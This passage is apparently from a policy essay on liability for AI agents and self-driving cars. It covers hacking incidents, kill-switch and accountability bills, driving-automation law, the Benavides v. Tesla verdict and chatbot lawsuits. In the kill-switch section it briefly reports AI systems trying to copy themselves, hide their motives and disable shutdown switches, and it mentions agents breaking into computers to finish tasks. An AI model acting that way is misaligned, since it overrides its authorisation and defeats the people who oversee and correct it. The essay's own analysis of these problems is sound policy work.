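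At the hearing, Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Hacking tests would be a sensible place to start, since they are dangerous. Only a few companies run them, so they would meet even the requirement that an activity be uncommon, which Shavell criticizes.

### Does one incident make the next one foreseeable?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the company involved in the first incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way. Kajunju thinks later incidents are "at a minimum knowing", which could help prosecutors under the CFAA.

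Knowing that an AI might break into a computer is not the same as intending it to, so knowledge of the risk is not enough for a hacking charge. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people but doesn't intend those deaths. Knowledge of the risk is a much stronger argument in negligence, where a court asks what a careful company would have expected. The argument also applies to competitors, since a careful developer reads about other companies' accidents. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to check its own records.

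The same reasoning may discourage companies from publicly reporting incidents. Suppose a company discovers a break-in that only it knows about. There is a 10% chance of another one, which would cause $20 million of harm, and the company will have to pay only if the court learns about the first. If it reports the break-in, its expected liability is $2 million. If it stays silent, there is a 25% chance that the first incident will come out during the lawsuit, so its expected liability is $500,000. To make silence as expensive as reporting, a court would have to add a $60 million penalty for concealment, three times the harm itself.

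Excusing companies for incidents they have published would give them less reason to prevent the next one. Air safety law offers a better model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Claimants cannot use its official reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents would reduce the legal risk of writing a frank report. Legislators could also make reporting compulsory.

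### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would do that for the largest developers. The threshold is $500 million a year, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill* (2026), which republishes Politico's account of the text. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, such as the model itself and records of its activity, so that investigators could work out what had happened.

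The department could order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Lack of intention protects the company under the hacking statute, but under this bill it would allow the government to step in, whether the model is a tool, a product or a service.

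The bill also addresses the incentive to give up control. Under some liability rules, a company could reduce what it might have to pay by making its model impossible to stop, but the bill would make doing so illegal. It would not help with smaller developers, and openly released models are also a difficulty because their developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. More fundamentally, Semafor questions whether a switch would work on a model that resists being turned off. AI systems have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable such switches. A legal duty to have a working switch would at least give companies a reason to test for such resistance.

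The bill has not become law. In late November, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, which may help the bill if somebody has to reintroduce it.

### The senators' proposal

Ohm was speaking at a hearing on "rogue AI" that Senator Josh Hawley chaired on 30 September 2026. Hawley summed up his own view as "if you break it, you pay for it". With the Democratic senator Chris Murphy he announced the *AI Agent Accountability Act*, which would amend the CFAA to cover break-ins by AI agents. According to 葉, it would work as follows:

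- **Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they had failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.
- **Operators**, meaning those who run an agent, would be liable for knowingly letting it cause hacking damage through recklessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this more simply as liability for reckless deployment.
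- **The US attorney general** and the attorneys general of the states could bring cases against both.

Sources differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill by 1 October. Roll Call described it as upcoming that morning, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported later that day that they had introduced it. Either way, it has not become law. Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called these "morally binding", but they give an injured company no grounds to sue. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a *CLAIM Act* in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

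Hawley and Murphy's test for developers would require prosecutors to show that the developer should have known its agent could hack, but not that it should have expected a particular break-in. A company would gain little by not measuring its model's hacking ability, because the test includes what it should have known. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so developers would have a reason to strengthen them and to remove hacking skills from agents that do not need them, such as one that books gym classes.

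The criminal part is harder to justify. "Should have known" is the standard of negligence, and criminal law usually requires something worse than carelessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. An executive facing that risk might cancel useful security research, including pre-release tests of what a model can do. Civil liability on the same terms would preserve most of the incentive to be careful, if it covered the financial losses that negligence law tends to exclude.

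## What happened when driving law tied responsibility to autonomy?

The question of who is responsible for an autonomous machine arose with cars before it did with AI agents, and legislators have answered it in more detail for cars. In some countries, the person behind the wheel is responsible while the car helps them drive, but largely protected while it drives itself.

SAE International, an engineering association, grades cars from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over while the car is within its set conditions.

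The most important legal distinction is between Level 2 (driver assistance) and Level 3 (automated driving). It depends on who has to watch the road, not on how well the car drives, so a Level 2 car may handle city streets that a Level 3 car cannot.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister can authorise a car as self-driving if its designers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. The government's safety principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation names a feature and the places and conditions it covers, so a car might legally be self-driving on a motorway but not in town.

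Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. This company should be in good financial standing, which reduces the risk that it will be unable to pay if it is held responsible. If one of its cars commits a traffic infraction, the minister may suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which is a much bigger threat to a carmaker than a speeding fine.

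The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on, and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives. They still have to be fit to drive, pay tolls and avoid using a car that is obviously in a dangerous state. They lose the protection if they tamper with the car to make the feature work where it is not authorised.

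A car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set time. The user keeps the immunity until that time runs out. If the user doesn't respond in time, they are still not guilty of an offence that results from the car failing to handle the lack of response safely. If the user takes over and an offence results from something the car did earlier, they are protected unless their own driving also fell below the standard of a careful driver.

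This immunity covers only criminal law. As CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, insurers meet civil claims under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove fault. It can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. If the self-driving entity breaks the rules, the minister can also order it to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

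The arrangement is good for victims, but the carmaker pays the insurer only if the insurer shows that the carmaker was liable. That usually means proving carelessness, or a defect under the 1987 product law, whose old defences still apply. Insurers are much better placed than an injured pedestrian to bring such claims, since they see many similar crashes and can afford experts. They can also charge more to insure a model that crashes often, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even if no claim succeeds.

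British drivers cannot rely on the new immunity yet. According to Carrilho's September 2026 summary for the website Net Zero Compare, the government still has to pass detailed regulations and was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

Germany started earlier but moved less responsibility away from the user. Its Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. Someone who switches the system on is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over promptly when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that they should. The car must record the time and place whenever control passes between the person and the system. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable without fault up to a fixed limit, and compulsory insurance covers this. Since 2021 the law has also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, if a human "technical supervisor"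 can switch them off remotely.

### Choosing a side of the line

A carmaker can largely choose whether the law treats its system as self-driving. Britain authorises only cars designed to drive unmonitored, so a company that tells drivers to keep watching stays outside the scheme, however capable its car is. The Act limits one abuse of this choice by restricting marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

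Tesla has sold Autopilot as driver assistance that works on many kinds of road. Mercedes-Benz instead offered more automation in fewer conditions with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. According to InsideEVs, the US version cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather. The German version worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph).

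Mercedes has since left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. It calls the replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, "Level 2++", a grade that is not on SAE's scale. The system can drive in cities, but the driver is always responsible, as Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* notes. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system* reports that Mercedes planned to introduce it in German cities from the end of 2026. BMW has made a similar change. Its newer assistance system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost of its former Level 3 system, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026).

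There is little evidence that the two companies were avoiding liability. Mercedes cited American regulation and the system's value to customers instead, according to WardsAuto. Getting approval for a Level 3 system in the United States means dealing with each state separately. Heise adds that too few customers wanted a system with so many restrictions.

Carmakers still have an incentive to sell their technology as driver assistance. Suppose a company can sell the same technology in two ways. As an automated system for motorway traffic jams, it causes $400 of expected harm per car, and the company pays for all of it. As driver assistance for any road, it causes $900, but the company pays only a third, or $300, because courts blame the driver for the rest. The company therefore saves $100 per car by selling the assistance version, even though that version causes $500 more harm. The saving would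 disappear if the company had to pay for about 44% of the assistance version's harm.

Some of the extra harm comes from customers using the system on more roads, which they value. But the company would also have less reason to restrict the system to roads it can handle.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal Tesla crash in almost exactly those proportions. George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator and taken the car to 62 mph, above the 45 mph limit Autopilot applied on that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

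The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the evidence before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or warn McGee. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut him out for not paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did little to restrict it.

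In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The claimants pointed out that General Motors already confined its competing system, Super Cruise, to approved roads. Tesla's marketing also conflicted with its manual. The company had stated in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

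Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and it had a strong case. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to watch the road, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or lessened the collision. One of the claimants' own experts conceded that McGee might have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom let the claims over Autopilot's design and warnings go to trial, but dismissed two others. Stempel (2025) reports that she did not think the admissions of McGee, the driver, made him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Tesla had been more successful at blaming drivers in lawsuits that the drivers themselves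 had brought.

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It valued the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

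The punitive damages raise Tesla's payment from a third of the harm to nearly twice the harm. That could be about right for deterrence if Tesla lost on this scale in roughly half of all similar crashes and paid nothing in the others. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that most such cases had ended in dismissal or settlement before this verdict, and that Tesla had refused to settle this one for $60 million.

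Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was listed as pending in August. Florida's attorney general supports Tesla in the appeal, according to Electrek. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March.

Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver. The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" misleading.

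In the Benavides appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. The brief argues that Tesla is being punished because it offered some driver assistance and the jury concluded that it should therefore have offered more. The claimants had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

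The Chamber's objection is strongest when applied to braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and another car may hit it from behind. The objection is much weaker when applied to the road restriction, which would have enforced a limit that Tesla had already put in its manual. If carmakers respond to the verdict by restricting their systems to suitable roads and locking out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, the verdict will have made driver assistance more controllable. The verdict would do harm if carmakers stopped offering useful assistance altogether, but customer demand makes that unlikely.

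### Handing back control before a crash

About 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the SUV, Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert. A person bending down for a phone could not have done anything useful in that time. But if legal responsibility depended only on who was in control at the moment of impact, it would fall on McGee.

Other crashes have followed the same pattern. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had switched off less than a second before impact. A simple explanation is that the system switches off when it can no longer handle the situation or when the driver finally brakes. Some people suspected Tesla of designing it this way to avoid blame, but NHTSA did not find that.

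Reporting rules can stop a late handover from hiding the system's role. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla's published safety statistics have used five seconds. McGee's crash would count under either cutoff. Counting a crash this way doesn't determine who was at fault, so a carmaker can report a crash and still argue that the driver caused it.

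Britain's Act also covers fault, at least in criminal law. A warning 1.65 seconds before impact cannot make the user responsible, because the user must have enough time to prepare and take over. But a defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence will be the car's records, so access to them is important. Germany's requirement to record every handover prevents a manufacturer from protecting itself by keeping no records.

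A driver who overrides the system has no immunity under the British definition, because someone who is controlling the car's motion is not a user-in-charge. In July 2026 American investigators found that a Tesla driver who had crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee's case was harder because he was pressing the accelerator while Autopilot was still steering.

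### Five levels for AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes applying the lesson of driving law to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how freely the system can access outside tools and websites. A Level 1 agent does a simple, predefined task, while a Level 5 agent pursues broad goals in an open environment with very little human involvement.

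Interface would place most of the liability on users at the lower levels and shift it to developers as autonomy rose. It would often hold the companies behind an agent jointly responsible. It also suggests that strict liability might suit Level 5 agents, and perhaps Level 4 agents whose built-in checks do not reduce the risk enough. The brief is less clear about Level 3, where responsibility begins to shift in one passage but users are still "in charge" in another.

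Interface expects this to encourage control, because if Level 5 agents carried more liability, developers might prefer Level 3 or 4 agents that ask for approval before spending money. That is plausible, and it would reverse the incentive to escape liability by making a system more autonomous. But when Mercedes and BMW moved to a lower level, they ended up with systems that drive in more places while a human stays responsible. A developer could similarly add approval prompts to a powerful agent, call it Level 3 and turn its users into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little control over.

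The developer's liability for Lena's agent would depend on how the agent was graded. The agent used the open internet and decided for itself how to get her into the gym class, so it was probably at Level 4 or 5 and its developer would be liable. If it had first asked her to "allow changes to reservations" and she had tapped yes, the developer could argue for Level 3, even though the agent would have been just as dangerous to Tom.

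British law has less of this problem because it sets one threshold instead of four. A public authority decides, before anyone gets hurt, whether to authorise a car to drive itself in certain conditions. Under Interface's scale, a court would have to grade the agent's autonomy after the harm, and Interface concedes that researchers do not yet have good ways to measure it.

The most useful part of driving law for AI agents may be its definition of a proper handover. The British requirements for a transition demand translate well:

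| What a car must do | What an AI agent could do |
|---|---|
| Make a demand that any lawful user can perceive | State in plain words what it wants to do and who would be affected |
| Give the user enough time to take over | Wait for an answer, overnight if necessary |
| Keep driving safely and legally in the meantime | Take only steps that are lawful and easy to undo |
| Alert the user again when the time runs out | Tell the user that the request has expired |
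| Cope safely if nobody responds | Treat silence as a refusal |

A developer that met these conditions could fairly ask the user to take responsibility for approving the action. Otherwise, the developer would remain liable, whatever level of autonomy it claimed for its agent. The last condition should be easier to meet for agents than for cars, because a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash, while an agent that stops trying to book a gym class usually just leaves its user without a place.

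Authorisation would be harder to copy for AI agents. Driving is a bounded task with detailed traffic laws, and regulators can compare a car with a competent human driver on the same road. A general-purpose agent may book classes and transfer money, and no single human standard covers both. Regulators could still authorise agents for particular tasks, as Britain authorises self-driving cars for particular roads. A payments agent, for example, might need a regulator's approval to make transfers above a certain amount without asking the user.

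A British driver will be able to rely on the government's judgment that a car is safe to use unmonitored, but Lena's agent had no such authorisation. Interface therefore recommends that users keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing their agents. Otherwise, people might carelessly pick the most autonomous agent because somebody else would pay for its mistakes.

Foreseeability is also much simpler for automated cars than for AI agents. When an automated car causes harm, it is nearly always through a collision, so nobody can seriously argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. An agent can defame someone, lose their money or break into a company's computer systems, and each of these raises a separate argument over what the developer should have expected.

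Compulsory insurance may be the hardest part to transfer to AI agents. Every car needs it anyway, victims can trace the insurer through the number plate, and insurers know from long experience what crashes cost. AI agents have no equivalent of the number plate, and their victims may never find out which agent harmed them. Interface suggests identifying agents and logging their actions, which would help with both problems. An insurer would still struggle to price a policy for Lena's agent, which might make a stranger miss a gym class or cause an outage at a cloud company. It could price the risk more easily if the agent could use only one booking site and spend no more than $50.

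## Has liability changed how companies build AI and other products?

Mercedes and BMW replaced their most automated driving systems with ones that leave the driver responsible, but liability was only one of several possible reasons. Most claims about how liability affects design are similarly uncertain. Researchers have made more progress with older industries, where they can compare companies before and after a wave of lawsuits or a change in the law. Even there, evidence is scarce. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) note in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that a comprehensive 2004 survey listed only four empirical studies of product liability since 1978.

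### Research spending and medical devices

One of the earliest large studies found that liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Up to a moderate level, higher liability costs went with more new products, but very high costs went with fewer. At the sample average, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. The study compared companies at one time, so some of the link could run the other way. A company that develops many new products may look riskier to its insurer and pay more for cover.

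*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. When patients brought mass lawsuits over one type of device, the companies they sued became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices of that type. The slowdown lasted as long as the litigation, about seven years on average, and applications recovered from around the second year after it ended. Competitors that were not sued slowed down about half as much. The defendants' other product lines did not slow down.

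The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so fewer reports could mean fewer patients. The companies' patents provide some separate support, because they show that research shifted towards safety while the lawsuits lasted.

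Some of the delay may come from the law of evidence. A redesign can suggest that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies worry about this. A lawsuit over a dangerous chatbot could likewise give the developer a reason to put off fixing it.

The study also suggests that companies may face fewer lawsuits when they keep quiet about incidents. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of certain devices report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but hidden reports made no difference. Requiring AI companies to publish their incidents would probably increase the number of claims against them.

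### Companies that left the market

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with such implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had much more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, including from products that had caused no trouble.

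In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. The loss of supplies therefore probably mattered more than any loss of demand. In the published version (2022), Galasso and Luo also found a large fall in implant innovation and no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

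In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not subtract the cost of any injuries the devices would have caused.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A big developer might earn very little from a medical start-up that uses its model, and could cut the start-up off rather than risk being sued if the start-up goes bankrupt. This is a real drawback of holding developers liable for their customers' products. But DuPont sold a general-purpose material, so an exemption like the 1998 one would suit a company that only rents out computers much better than the company that trained the model.

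Small aircraft are another example of withdrawal. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. High interest rates may also have contributed to the fall in sales.

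### What happened when aircraft owners lost the right to sue

Congress tried to revive the small-aircraft industry with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small planes, soon started again.

The age limit also gave Helland and Tabarrok an unusually clean test of liability's effect, because a plane's design does not change when it turns 18, but after 1994 its users lost the right to sue the maker at that age. In a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003, they found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once the maker was no longer liable. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes their later estimate of the drop, about 13.6%, and their view that modest decreases in flying explained much of it. Owners flew the exempted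 planes less often, and less often at night. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

This is good evidence for Shavell's argument that compensation can make potential victims less careful. It does not show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, because the comparison was set up to hold design constant. The finding also applies better to Lena, who can choose what her agent may do, than to Tom, who can do almost nothing to avoid harm.

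### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

The timing of safety changes at AI companies suggests that lawsuits had some effect. Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, after several more lawsuits, the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and introduce age checks (Fortune, 2025).

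OpenAI also responded quickly. On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, it published a post promising to do more for people in distress, according to *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (Belanger, 2025). *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (Yu, 2025) reports that the company announced parental controls a week later. They became available on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. A developer can change a chatbot much faster than makers of medical devices could bring out new products, which took them years, and each day of delay could add to the claims against the developer.

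The dates are much weaker evidence about the effect of legal categories. Character.AI made its first changes seven months before the judge in *Garcia* allowed the claims that treated the app as a product to proceed, and OpenAI acted before any judge had decided whether ChatGPT was a product. Both companies may have expected to lose the argument over product status, but they may equally have wanted to limit the damage to their reputations.

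Meta's conduct in the same period suggests that bad publicity alone can lead a company to change its product. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen's Suicide* (2025), Reuters reported in August that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have flirtatious conversations with children. Meta soon restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. Galasso and Luo cite a similar case from medicine, where press coverage of accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to develop more features that limit radiation.

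Politicians and regulators also put pressure on the companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. California passed its law on companion chatbots in October. Two weeks later, senators proposed banning AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes that decision to lawmakers as well as lawsuits.

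Character.AI also had commercial reasons. It had hired a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, partly to improve its reputation on safety, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). These causes are hard to separate even in principle, because lawsuits attract reporters and give politicians examples to use.

### Did the chatbots become more controllable?

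Most of the changes limited who could use a chatbot or let someone else supervise it, and fewer changed how the model behaved.

| Change | Type of measure | Effect on what the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's pop-ups about mental health resources | Warning | None |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Age limit | None, though minors lose access to those chats |
| OpenAI's parental controls | Supervision | Less sensitive content, if a parent chooses that setting |
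| OpenAI's plan to move sensitive chats to a model that reasons before answering | Change of model | Different answers when the system detects distress |

An age limit can still be the right precaution, but it does not protect vulnerable adults, such as several of those whose deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI.

The weakness of warnings and referrals is that a model can keep repeating them while the conversation carries on. In a passage from its defence in the Raine case, quoted by AEI, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis hotlines, people he trusted and other help more than 100 times. If that is right, OpenAI had trained the model to recognise danger, but pausing the conversation might have done more than repeating the advice.

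Announced safeguards may also work badly in practice. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an October 2026 review in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". The chatbot had not reliably directed teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The finding is awkward for OpenAI because it had developed its parental controls with the same nonprofit, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025).

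Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that companies can quietly reverse voluntary changes, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. The second point resembles what happened with homebuilt planes. If only well-known companies worry about lawsuits, some of the danger will move to other companies.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its lack of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company also had much larger competitors, so the lawsuits may have hastened a failure that was coming anyway.

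Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Wired reported that Disney had asked for the bankruptcy so it could get the technology without the legal claims, according to Park's *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (2026). In a typical bankruptcy sale, the buyer takes the assets it wants and the court deals with the old debts.

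This looks like the judgment-proof problem in practice. CNN reports that the company has between $50 million and $100 million in assets, which many creditors may have to share. Its investors had already received much more. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the founders. Investors in the next chatbot company could reasonably conclude that they can take their profits before anyone sues. It was therefore important that Garcia also sued Google and the founders, because Google can pay.

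The sale may still lead to some safety improvements. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They have not formally objected but reserved the right to. Disney would also be responsible for any harm caused by its own use of the technology, and it has a valuable reputation with families to protect.

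### Insurers and risk disclosures

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude harm arising from generative AI. A business without this cover may use AI less or demand that its supplier agree to pay for any losses, but the developer does not learn from either response which safeguards to build.

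Insurance that depends on safety tests gives developers clearer guidance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. If passing the audit lowers the premium, a safety control can save a developer money before anyone sues. How much this improves safety depends on whether the audit tests how an agent behaves in difficult conditions or mostly checks that the company has written policies.

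Companies also name AI liability in their financial reports. Microsoft, for example, has warned investors for years that flawed AI systems could expose it to legal liability. Such warnings are weak evidence of safer design, because listing a risk helps protect a company from shareholder lawsuits whether or not it tries to reduce that risk.

### How to measure the effect of a legal category

A good study would need a change in legal category that affected some AI products but not similar ones. American court rulings are a poor basis for such a study because judges have decided few cases, many disputes settle before a verdict, and the companies that get sued may have had worse products from the start.

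The EU's new product liability directive offers a better opportunity to measure liability's effect, because it applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Researchers could test the same company's agents before and after that date, both in the EU and in a country that keeps its old law, such as Britain. If the share of irreversible actions for which the agents asked for approval rose from 50% to 75% in the EU and from 50% to 65% in Britain, the ten-point difference between those increases would be an estimate of the directive's effect.

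That comparison fails if the company sells one version everywhere. Both figures would then rise to 75% and the estimated effect would be zero, even if the directive had caused the whole improvement. Researchers could avoid this by comparing safeguards within one product, because the directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses. For example, a household agent might control the heating and also pay bills. If its safeguards against scalding people improved much more than its safeguards against wasting their money, liability would be a plausible reason, particularly if the two had been improving at the same rate before the directive.

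The timing also makes the directive's effect hard to measure. The EU adopted it in 2024, so careful companies may have made their changes early, and a comparison between November 2026 and January 2027 would miss them. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, so after about a year it will be hard to separate the directive's effect from the Act's. There are also few leading developers, so one company's new strategy could outweigh the effect of the law.

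Building on the aircraft study, researchers could also compare people who bought the same device just before and just after the cutoff. These buyers would have the same software but different rights to sue. The comparison could show whether stronger rights make users less careful, though it would reveal little about how liability affects design.

Whichever comparison they choose, researchers need records of how the products behaved beforehand. They can download an openly released model and test it years later, but a company can replace a commercial agent's approval prompts, default permissions and stop controls overnight, without keeping the old version available. The best baseline will be lost unless someone tests those products before 9 December 2026.
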